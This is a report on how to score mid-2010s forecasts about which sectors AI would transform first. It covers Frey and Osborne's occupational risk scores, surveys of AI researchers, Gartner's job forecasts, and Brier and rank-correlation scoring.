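# Scoring mid-2010s forecasts about which sectors AI would transform first

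## What people expected AI to change first, 2013 to 2018

Between 2013 and 2018, many people forecast which kinds of work artificial intelligence (AI) would change first. Economists rated occupations by how easily machines could take them over. Consultancies and government bodies ranked industries, AI researchers answered surveys about when a machine would drive a truck or write a bestseller, and companies and well-known scientists promised particular advances by specific years. In the United States, the most publicised forecasts led to congressional hearings and government reports, according to a 2022 review by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so this report can assess how accurate the forecasts were and where they went wrong.

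### What deep learning had just achieved

The forecasts began with advances in deep learning, a way of training neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple connected units. Engineers give the network examples with the right answers, such as a photograph and the word "cat", and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until the network's outputs match, so nobody has to write down what a cat looks like. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas by the 1980s, but they lacked the data and chips to make them work well until around 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters on roughly a million labelled photographs, and set a new record on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition.

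Speech recognition improved at about the same time. *Springtime for AI*, in Scientific American, reports that the first deep-learning products reached the public in 2012 and were for understanding speech, and that software that identified the contents of a photograph followed soon after. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, then trained a network to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and the network matched or beat human experts at many of them. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

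All of these tasks came with many labelled examples or a score to maximize, and with a limited set of possible answers. Most language tasks lacked these features, and results there were much weaker (translation, which deep learning had clearly improved, was the main exception). Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, collected the evidence in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He describes an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen systems that answered questions about a short passage by highlighting the right words in it. The systems got 75% right on average. Jia and Liang then added distracting sentences to the passages, such as a line about an invented quarterback in an invented bowl game in a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks. Accuracy fell to 36%, which suggests that the systems had been matching surface patterns.

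Products followed the same pattern. Facebook launched M, a general-purpose assistant, in August 2015 and later cut it back to a few chores such as calendar entries. Marcus knew of nobody who had even tried applying deep learning to common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Forecasters in 2016 therefore saw machines that could recognize images and speech rather well but could not hold a conversation, which helps explain much of what they wrote.

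### The economists' rule, and why forecasters stretched it

Economists already had a theory of how computers affect jobs from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping is routine, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are nonroutine because, although most adults find them easy, nobody can state the rules they follow. In this theory, computers replace people at routine work and make them more productive at nonroutine thinking, such as diagnosis or management.

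Evidence supported the rule. Autor and his co-authors combined official descriptions of US jobs with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that routine work had declined, and nonroutine work that involved thinking or dealing with people had grown, mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest. They also qualified the rule, calling the need for explicit instructions a constraint "at present" and mentioning in a footnote that neural networks were software under development that had so far mattered little.

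Ten years later, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that the constraint had gone. Programmers could not write rules for a skill that nobody could put into words, but machine learning software could pick up the pattern from data. It needed a large supply of examples and a measurable standard of success. Translators at the United Nations, for instance, had produced a huge stock of documents in six languages against which engineers could check a translation program. Wherever such data existed, Frey and Osborne thought, engineers could already automate almost any task, except those requiring any of three groups of hard-to-automate skills that they called bottlenecks.

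Driving was the forecasters' main example. In 2004 Levy and Murnane had used a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Detailed three-dimensional road maps had reduced much of the problem to comparing sensor data with the map. Reading medical scans looked, if anything, easier, because matching a scan to a diagnosis resembled labeling pictures in ImageNet. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists reading scans, driving, writing news articles and extracting information from legal documents among the tasks that commentators at the time came to see as open to large-scale automation.

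The table sets the 2003 rule beside the 2013 revision.

| Kind of task | Examples from 2003 | Effect of computers expected in 2003 | Frey and Osborne's view in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, with information | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller work | Computers replace much of it | Replacement continues, across most office support |
| Routine, manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Machines replace much of it | Replacement continues, with more dexterous robots |
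| Nonroutine, thinking and dealing with people | Diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing | Computers make people more productive | Software is entering diagnosis and will soon do legal writing; persuading stays human |
| Nonroutine, manual | Truck driving, cleaning | Little effect either way | Truck driving goes soon, cleaning gradually |

The three bottlenecks were perception and manipulation in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Warehouses suit robots in a way that family homes do not. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, solved warehouse navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. It was harder to argue that creativity was a bottleneck, since programs already composed music and drew pictures. Frey and Osborne answered that the difficulty lies in specifying what makes a new work good, which people disagree about, rather than in producing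 one. So they dropped the requirement for explicit rules for driving, but kept a similar requirement for creative work, that there be an explicit standard of quality. Much of their ranking of occupations depends on that choice.

### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers had their own rule of thumb, Moravec's paradox, which holds that what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.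 Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined the ancient skills of seeing and moving until they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it and find it hard.

It is doubtful how far anyone should rely on Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that nobody has ever tested it. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and plenty are hard for both (predicting share prices), but researchers find these dull or hopeless and leave them out. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a paradox. He adds that vision was a standard example until around 2012, when it largely stopped being one because of deep learning. The paradox gave no warning of this breakthrough, which mattered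 most to the forecasts of the following years, and that seems a serious weakness in a forecasting rule.

Forecasters in the mid-2010s accepted only half of Moravec's paradox. They agreed that robots would keep struggling to handle irregular objects. But a strict reading of the paradox would also have put driving late and mathematics early, and they mostly expected the opposite. They thought driving would change early because machines could now see, and that science would change late because it seemed to need originality.

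### Four families of forecast

Economists contributed automation-risk studies. The best known, by Frey and Osborne, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk, a figure reported around the world. Studies of this type give each occupation on an official list an automation-risk score, from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be automatable, based on the skills it requires. They cover many occupations, 702 in this case, but are hard to check later because they are vague about timing. Frey and Osborne gave the period only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

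Surveys of AI researchers are a better source of dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the main one, conducted in 2016. The survey asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would be able to do each of a list of precisely described tasks. For each task, the paper gives the year by which the pooled answers put the chance at 50%. These years ranged from the 2020s for translating languages, writing essays and driving trucks to around mid-century for writing bestselling books and performing surgery.

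Consultancies and governments wrote sector reports that ranked industries or counted workers across a whole economy, mainly for people deciding where to invest or what to regulate. An early and influential report from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated in 2013 that sophisticated algorithms could substitute for about 140 million full-time knowledge workers worldwide. The different kinds of forecast were not independent of one another. Frey and Osborne cite that figure and also rely on McKinsey for the falling price of robots and the growing market for household ones, so agreement between an academic study and a consultancy's report may be weaker evidence than it seems.

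The last family is statements by companies and individual scientists, many of which gave a year. Carmakers and technology firms named the year in which cars would drive themselves. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Andrew Ng, another prominent deep-learning researcher, gave no date but said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". Such statements are often easy to check, but they come from people with products to sell or a field to promote, and earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. Frey and Osborne recall that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, promised in 1970 a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

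### The order most of them shared

Although their methods differed, most of these forecasters expected roughly the same sequence, with transport, office administration and factory work changing early and creative, social and scientific work changing late. Frey and Osborne describe two waves of automation with a plateau between them. The first wave replaces most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff, and production workers, along with cashiers, telemarketers and many service workers. Progress then slows while engineers struggle to make machines dexterous, which protects repair and maintenance workers for a time. The second wave requires machines with creative and social intelligence. Until those exist, managers, teachers, most health workers, artists, engineers and scientists are fairly safe. Risk could vary even within a single office, where paralegals were at high risk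 and the lawyers they worked for were at low risk.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 broadly agreed. They expected AI to drive trucks well before it could write a bestselling book, though they expected it to write high-school essays slightly before it drove trucks, which fits the pattern less well. Frey and Osborne expected that large databases of code would eventually allow algorithms to write programs to a human's specification, and that software engineering "may soon largely be computerisable". But they still placed computing, engineering and science jobs mostly in the low-risk group.

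Some people disagreed, for different reasons. Marcus thought the technology was close to its limits. He accepted that perception had improved, but argued that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs further from them. He cited research in which networks mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs. No healthy person makes the turtle mistake, he noted, so Ng's one-second test was wrong as stated. The stop sign errors matter for driving, where unusual cases are the dangerous ones, and Marcus warned that driverless cars might disappoint after so many promises. François Chollet, a deep-learning engineer at Google, had written in December 2017 that vision and speech were already in "diminishing returns territory".

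Many economists doubted that capable machines would mean fewer jobs. They could hold this view and still accept every claim about what the machines would be able to do. Fears of mass unemployment had arisen before, in the 1950s and 1960s, and faded when growth picked up.

### Capability, deployment and jobs

The two sorts of dissenter were disagreeing with different forecasts. This report distinguishes three kinds. A capability forecast is about when AI will be able to do a task at a stated standard, for example "By 2027 AI will be able to drive a truck on the highway as well as a professional." A deployment forecast is about when, where or how widely people will use AI for the task, for example "By 2027 driverless trucks will carry a tenth of long-distance freight." A job-effect forecast is about employment, hiring or pay, for example "By 2027 there will be a quarter fewer truck drivers."

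Any of these can come true while the others fail. A self-driving truck that works well may go unused because human drivers are cheap, the equipment is expensive, the law forbids it, or the public objects. Frey and Osborne list all these obstacles but leave them out of their estimates. Even useful inventions can spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

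Wide use does not necessarily cut jobs either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of warehouses, where partial automation may lower prices and bring in more online orders, so total employment may rise even though each building needs fewer people. Workers may also move to other tasks within the same job, as legal staff do when software takes over document review. A single job title can also cover different kinds of work. Some estimates put three million US drivers at risk from self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million of them drove heavy trucks, and some of those delivered cement rather than driving the highway routes that suit the technology best.

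The opposite error is also possible. Employment in an occupation may shrink because of self-service websites or offshoring, and a forecaster who predicted that AI would cause the decline will then look right about the job losses despite being wrong about AI.

Even people who knew the subject well constantly confused the three. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, but they also wrote that computers were "likely" to replace most workers in the first wave. The Bureau's otherwise careful review describes their 47 percent figure as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by that much in 20 years.

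## Turning an old forecast into a claim that can be scored

To score a forecast, you decide whether it came true, using rules that someone else could apply with the same result, and then compare it with a simpler guess. The arithmetic takes minutes. Deciding whether the forecast came true takes most of the effort, because forecasters in the 2010s rarely defined the event they had in mind, and anyone who knows how things stood in 2026 can easily pick an interpretation that makes them look right or wrong. It helps to make the choices about interpretation in a fixed order and write each one down before looking at the outcome.

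### Choosing which forecasts to score

People remember conspicuous failures, such as Minsky's 1970 forecast, but once a forecast comes true, it soon seems obvious. A scorer who works from memory will therefore include too many failures, and one who uses lists supplied by the forecasters will include too many successes. Setting a selection rule beforehand and scoring every forecast that meets it, including the dull ones, guards against both biases.

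The Bureau of Labor Statistics used a rule of this kind in its 2022 review, which followed the 27 occupations given as examples in four widely cited works on automation. Levermore (2023) scored all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published tables of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) notes that he has never changed the original wording.

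None of these rules is perfect. Writers pick vivid occupations as examples, so we may learn little from the Bureau's 27 about the hundreds that nobody mentioned. Brooks chose his own questions, so his record covers only those he felt able to answer. He nearly added a forecast that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

### Going back to the original words

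The scorer next finds the earliest published version of the forecast and copies out the author, date, place, deadline, probability and kind of forecast (capability, deployment or job-effect). The scorer leaves blank anything the forecaster did not specify. People who later retell a forecast tend to fill in these blanks, as happened with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

Brooks made his predictions easy to check by labelling each one "no earlier than" a year or "by" a year. The first kind is wrong if the event happens before that year, and the second is wrong if it hasn't happened by then. When a deadline is vague, such as Frey and Osborne's "decade or two", a scorer can work out the earliest and latest dates the words allow and score the forecast at both. The vagueness matters only if the two verdicts differ, in which case the record should include both. A forecast that something will happen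 "soon" can come true but can never be proved wrong, because "soon" has no latest date.

Forecasts without probabilities are also hard to score. Gartner (2017), a research and advisory company, predicted in May of that year that by 2022 smart machines "may replace" highly trained professionals in tasks within medicine, law and IT. No outcome could have refuted this, so it should not be scored. A forecast that says "will" without qualification can be scored by reading it as 100 percent, which is harsh, or by assigning 90 percent to every such forecast and stating that assumption.

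Surveys give probabilities, but often not for the date being scored. Suppose researchers gave AI a 10 percent chance of being able to do a task within 3 years and a 50 percent chance within 10, and the scorer needs the probability at 5.5 years. Levermore rounds down to 10 percent. A straight line between the two points gives 10 + 40 × (2.5 / 7), or about 24 percent. Levermore acknowledges that rounding down unfairly makes the experts look more conservative than they were.

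### What "first" means

A claim that AI will change a sector first could be about the first commercial use, the share of the work that AI does, or the change in jobs. These measures can rank sectors differently. For example, translation ranks near the top by use but near the bottom by job losses. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew by 49 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to the Bureau's figures.

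The choice of measure matters even within a single workplace. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, visited companies that were adopting new technology, including a medical centre that had bought mobile robots to carry linen and waste. According to GAO's *Workforce Automation* (2019), officials there said that the robots had eliminated 17 positions and that the workers had moved to other positions. AI had at least begun to transform hospitals if the test is first commercial use, but it had hardly started if the test is share of hospital work. The effect on jobs depends on whether one counts positions or people.

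Brooks separates the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the whole economy, and thinks many people wrongly assume that they all move together. The share of work is probably the best of the three meanings for ranking sectors, since a single pilot project cannot satisfy it and a recession does not affect it much, but it is also the one that official statistics are least likely to contain.

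### Choosing the outcome measure

Because the ideal measure is usually missing, scorers have to use others, and each has blind spots.

| Measure | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Employment counts | Whether an occupation grew or shrank | The cause, and any change in tasks or pay |
| Growth relative to all jobs | Whether an occupation lost ground | That it may still have added jobs |
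| Adoption surveys | How many firms use a technology | How much of the work it does in each firm |
| Capability tests | Whether a system meets a stated standard | Whether anyone uses it, and results that laboratories keep private |
| Employers' stated reasons for job cuts | How often firms blame AI | People never hired, and firms that misstate the reason |

Cashiers show why the choice between the top two rows matters. The number of cashiers grew 2.8 percent between 2008 and 2018, while the total number of jobs grew 6.6 percent. A forecast that cashiers would become a smaller share of the workforce was therefore right for that decade, even though a forecast that there would be fewer of them was wrong.

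Capability tests also need a scoring rule, though they look more clear-cut. The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Nobody outside a laboratory can observe that. Levermore instead asked whether anyone had publicly done the task, and he notes that this probably undercounts successes.

Employment counts can mislead when occupation definitions or data sources change. US statisticians introduced revised lists of occupations in 2010 and 2019. They also changed how they code some jobs to deal with inflated titles, so most of the apparent decline in chief executives and executive secretaries is not a real change in the economy. Data sources also differ in whom they include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers found about 888,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners in 2009, while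 its projections series, which adds the self-employed, has 1,494,000 for 2018. Comparing those two figures gives growth of 68 percent, but within the projections series the number fell by 0.3 percent over the decade.

The pandemic makes any forecast that came due in 2020 or 2021 harder to score. The Bureau's review used projections that start from 2019, because employment in 2020 would have distorted the comparison. A scorer can similarly measure up to 2019 and again after the recovery, though the forecaster named neither date.

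Attributing a change to AI is harder than any of this. The number of computer programmers fell by 41 percent between 2008 and 2018, but the Bureau's researchers expect a further decline mostly because of offshoring. Telemarketing jobs halved over the same decade, which the researchers attribute mainly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

Asking employers does not settle the matter either. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 142,393 US job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of the total. In 2025, New York began requiring firms to disclose in their mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs are related to AI. In the following year, no notice cited it. The two sources cover different firms, but their results differ so much that the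 choice of source nearly determines the answer.

The safest approach is to judge separately whether the jobs disappeared and whether AI was the reason. Timing can help with the second question. If an occupation was already shrinking at the same rate in 1999, deep learning did not start the decline.

### Choosing a baseline

A forecaster deserves credit only for what a simpler method would have missed. For employment, the simplest method is to assume that the previous decade's trend will continue. Jobs for ticket and reservation agents fell by 36 percent between 1999 and 2009, and by 20.5 percent between 2008 and 2018. Anyone who predicted in 2013 that these jobs would keep declining was right, but extending the earlier trend would have given the same prediction.

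Official projections are a harder baseline to beat, at least for groups of occupations. The Bureau projected that its 27 occupations would grow by 7.8 percent in total between 2008 and 2018, and they grew by 7.5 percent. Its projections for single occupations were much less accurate. For example, it expected the number of programmers to fall by 3 percent, but the number fell by much more.

Levermore built his baselines for the AI survey from the forecasts themselves. He moved every date later or earlier by a fixed factor, such as 1.5, to see whether the researchers had the general pace right. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, which keeps the overall pace but removes any information about which task comes sooner. The shuffle is the better test for a question about order, but he ran it only once, and a single shuffle can score well by luck. Repeating it thousands of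 times would show how often random shuffles score as well as the experts' forecasts.

### The two formulas

The Brier score measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and random guesses between 0 and 100 percent average about 0.33.

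Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.81 and one of 60 percent scores 0.36, where lower is better. If you believe that an event has probability q and announce p, your expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so you do best by announcing the probability you believe.

To compare the forecaster with a baseline, divide one score by the other and subtract the result from 1:

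Skill = 1 − B(forecaster) / B(baseline)

A positive number means that the forecaster beat the baseline, and a negative one means that the baseline won.

Many forecasts from the 2010s contain no probability of a dated event, only an order. For these, the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items in the ranking, and d is the gap between an item's predicted rank and its actual rank. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula assumes no ties. If items tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and the score is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a forecaster who had the order right but expected everything thirty years too early would still score 1.

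### An invented example

Everything in this example is made up. In 2016, a forecaster estimates the chance that AI will do at least a tenth of each of three kinds of work in her country by the end of 2025. The baseline chance for each is 20 percent, because one in five earlier technologies there spread that far in ten years.

| Work | Her forecast, p | AI's share at the end of 2025 | Outcome, o | Her (p − o)² | Baseline's (0.2 − o)² |
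|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking essays | 0.7 | 30% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Inspecting bridges | 0.6 | 4% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Picking apples | 0.2 | 6% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Her Brier score is 0.49 / 3, or 0.163, and the baseline's is 0.72 / 3, or 0.24. Her skill is 1 − 0.163 / 0.24, or 0.32, so her squared error is about a third smaller than the baseline's.

She ranked essays first, bridges second and apples third. By AI's actual share of the work, the order was essays, apples, bridges. The differences in rank are 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Three items can be ordered in only six ways, and three of those score 0.5 or better, so a random order would do at least as well half the time.

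Suppose the 4 percent for bridges excludes inspections in which software finds the cracks and an engineer signs the report, and that including them raises the share to 15 percent. The outcome for bridges then becomes 1. Her squared errors now add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the baseline's to 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.32. The change in definition alone raises her skill from 0.32 to 0.78 and her rank correlation from 0.5 to 1. Disputes over what counts as a self-driving car raise the same problem. Brooks uses a separate label, "hemming and hawing", for cases where a technology appears to have arrived but still relies on undisclosed human help.

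### A hard case: Gartner's forecast for 2020

Some forecasts give exact numbers and a date but still cannot be scored. One example is a job-effect forecast in a press release of 13 December 2017, in which Gartner (2017) predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million, a net gain of half a million. Gartner also predicted that the gain would reach "two million net-new jobs" by 2025.

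Gartner's forecast is hard to score because Gartner named no country, gave no probability, described no method and did not define a job created by AI. The years the figures cover are also unclear. Gartner (2017) had published the same numbers on 3 October, adding that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created through 2019 and that the jobs created in 2020 would be enough "to overcome the deficit". If the 1.8 million lost jobs are for 2020 alone, the half-million gain can offset the earlier net losses only if those were half a million or less, and Gartner gave no figure for them. If the 1.8 million covers every year up to 2020, the arithmetic works, but the words "in 2020" are misleading. The Hindu reported the losses as 1.8 million "by 2019" and the new jobs as global, but neither detail is in Gartner's releases.

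If the scorer applies the forecast to the United States in calendar year 2020, scoring it requires counts of the jobs that existed because of AI and the jobs that disappeared because of it. Ordinary employment figures give only the net change from all causes. Gartner's predicted net change of half a million jobs would be 0.3 percent of the roughly 163 million US jobs in 2019, and the pandemic also affected employment in 2020.

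No official source recorded the causes either. GAO found in 2019 that federal data do not identify why employment shifts. The Census Bureau began asking firms about advanced technologies in 2018, but did not design the survey to measure the size of workforce changes. The Department of Labor agreed to look for better data, and by late 2020 it had produced a report, a conference and some working groups, which was too late to count that year's jobs. A global reading of the forecast has the same problem, because according to a report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, no agency or statistical system anywhere had a comprehensive way to collect the data needed to assess AI's impact on labour.

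Private counts have the same gap. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) dates the first job cuts that employers attributed to AI to 2023, so the series has no figures for 2020. A tally of cuts also cannot show how many jobs were created. Counting advertisements for machine-learning engineers would miss, for example, a warehouse worker whose employer expanded because software had lowered its costs. It is unclear whether Gartner meant to include that worker. The data gap remained in July 2026, when two senators were still pushing for better figures, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

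So this forecast should be recorded as "unresolvable", not "wrong". It should stay on the list, with unresolvable forecasts counted separately, because dropping them would reward forecasters for making claims that can't be checked. Parts of the release are easier to test. Gartner also expected manufacturing to suffer most through 2019 while demand for jobs in healthcare, education and the public sector kept growing, and employment counts can at least show whether employment in each sector grew or shrank.

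Gartner has since moved its predicted turning point to 2028. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) said AI's effect on global jobs would be neutral through 2026, with net creation by 2028, and in May 2026, Gartner (2026) again predicted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminates from 2028. A neutral effect is hard to reconcile with the 2017 forecast of two million net-new jobs in 2025, so the company seems to have abandoned its earlier view. But the newer forecasts don't measure AI's actual effect on jobs in 2025, so the 2017 forecast still can't be resolved.

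### Forecasts that people act on

A forecast can also change the thing it describes. In the November 2025 release, Gartner advised heads of IT to begin "restraining new hiring", especially for simple tasks. Its analysts were addressing more than 6,500 IT executives. If enough of them took the advice, entry-level jobs would shrink partly because managers believed in AI, whatever the software could do. Belief can also make a forecast look worse than it deserves. If young doctors had avoided radiology because of Hinton's remark, hospitals would have run short of radiologists and competed harder for them.

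A scorer should still grade such forecasts on what happened, because a forecaster could excuse any miss by guessing what would have happened if nobody had listened. It also helps to record whether the people concerned had a reason to react, and to check the order of events. If hiring fell before firms were using the tools, the cause may be expectations or something unrelated, such as a recession. Capability forecasts are less prone to this problem, but a laboratory may still adopt a published milestone as its target. The problem is worst for warnings, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm counts as a miss, however useful it was, unless the forecaster included a condition from the start, such as "unless hospitals train more radiologists".

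## How the occupation risk scores were made

The estimate that 47 percent of US employment was at risk comes from yes-or-no judgments about 70 occupations. A statistical model extended those judgments to 702 occupations, and a cut-off then separated high-risk occupations from the rest. Other researchers later used the same judgments, or the resulting scores, and arrived at figures as low as 9 percent. Much of this disagreement comes from choices about labels, models and cut-offs, and has little to do with what AI can do.

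### Seventy occupations, labelled by hand

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and required abilities of 903 occupations. They merged entries to fit the official list of occupations and left out occupations without data. The remaining 702 occupations covered 138 million jobs, about 97 percent of the total. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, to label 70 of the occupations as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable).

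Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations but do not say how many people took part. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes the participants as a small group. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) mistakenly says that 70 machine-learning experts helped with the labelling, and *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) repeats the figure.

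The labellers judged whether the tasks of a job could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they thought every task could be automated, perhaps after simplifying the work. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The question contained no date, and the "decade or two" timeframe came later. Because the question was about the equipment of the time, supplied with plenty of data, the answers are closer to a judgment about existing capability than to a forecast.

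*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reprints the labels. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, surveyors and loan officers. The 33 that got a 0 include surgeons, clergy, plumbers, waiters, economists, and hunters and trappers.

Coelli and Borland find some of the 1s hard to believe. Their main example is accountants and auditors, for whom O\*NET lists 17 tasks, including interviewing workers, supervising audits and advising management on how to change its operations. The computers of 2013 probably could not have done all of that. The label may not have been unusual, though. When Stephany and Lorenz asked Austrian experts a few years later about the 100 most common occupations in their country, 63 percent of those who answered said that technology would take over the typical tasks of accountants "to a significant degree" within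 ten years. That standard is much weaker than requiring technology to do every task, but it is probably what most people mean when they call a job automatable.

Coelli and Borland also object to the question's wording about big data, because it required the labellers to assume that the information would be available. Collecting information is a large part of many jobs, and the question left that work out. A claims adjuster, for example, has to find out what happened to the car before a person or program can decide what to pay. Coelli and Borland count 13 occupations labelled automatable that consist of nonroutine thinking work, and O\*NET rates "getting information" as average or above in importance and level for 12 of them.

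### Nine numbers for each occupation

To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed every occupation described in the same terms. They picked nine O\*NET measures to represent their three bottlenecks. Most of the measures record the level of an ability that the job demands. For example, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates at speed takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high level.

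The table shows the average of each measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, for occupations with low, medium and high automation-risk scores.

| Bottleneck | Measure | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| | Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
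| | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Jobs that score higher on the creative and social measures have lower risk, as the theory implies. The three physical measures show the opposite pattern. If robots' lack of dexterity is a bottleneck, jobs that require more dexterity should be safer, but the high-risk occupations require more of it on average than the low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne noticed that the medium-risk group scored high on these measures and took this as a sign that the need for dexterity was limiting automation in those jobs. They did not explain why the high-risk group scored just as high.

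Coelli and Borland found no clear relation between dexterity and being automatable in the 70 hand labels, but in the final scores, jobs that needed more dexterity had higher risk. They suggest this is because those jobs tend to need less persuasion and originality, which the model associated with higher risk. The pattern persisted in simpler models, so they mostly blame the labels. This is plausible, because sewing machine operators and electronics assemblers, who work with their fingers all day, were both labeled 1 (automatable).

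A real bottleneck should be enough to stop automation by itself, however easy the rest of the job is to automate, but Coelli and Borland also doubt that the model could represent this. In practice the scores rank occupations largely by how much originality and social skill they demand. This ranking produced much of the expected order, in which factory and office work would be automated early and creative and scientific work late.

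Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing these nine measures. Coelli and Borland count 246 job characteristics in O\*NET and point out that writing, design or complex problem-solving could also have represented creative intelligence.

### Spreading the labels to 702 occupations

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, which treats each occupation as a point positioned by its nine numbers. The nearest labelled occupations have the most influence on an occupation's score, so one surrounded by 1s scores near 1 and one surrounded by 0s scores near 0.

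The calculation has two stages. The classifier first estimates a number f, which can take any value and which Frey and Osborne describe as a measure of "automatability". It then squeezes f into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a score of 0.5, an f of 3 gives about 0.95, and an f of −3 gives about 0.05. The full method also averages over the uncertainty in f. The model defaults to an f of 0 for occupations unlike any of the labelled ones, so a score of about 0.5 can mean that a job resembles both kinds of labelled occupation or that it resembles neither.

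Frey and Osborne compared three versions of the classifier. They split the 70 occupations in half at random, trained each version on one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this a hundred times. Their main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random occupation labelled 1 than to a random one labelled 0, both drawn from the test half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The best version reached 0.894, and the simplest, an ordinary logistic regression, reached 0.827.

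An AUC near 0.9 measures only how well the scores agree with the labels, so it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If the group in Oxford had wrongly believed that every job needing originality was safe, and had applied that belief consistently, the classifier would have learned it from one half of the occupations, reproduced it on the other half, and still had an excellent AUC. Frey and Osborne say the test shows that their judgments were consistently related to the O\*NET measures, and they add that nobody can tell whether an occupation is truly automatable until someone has automated it.

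They go too far, I think, only in one place, where they call their findings robust to the choice of the 70 occupations.

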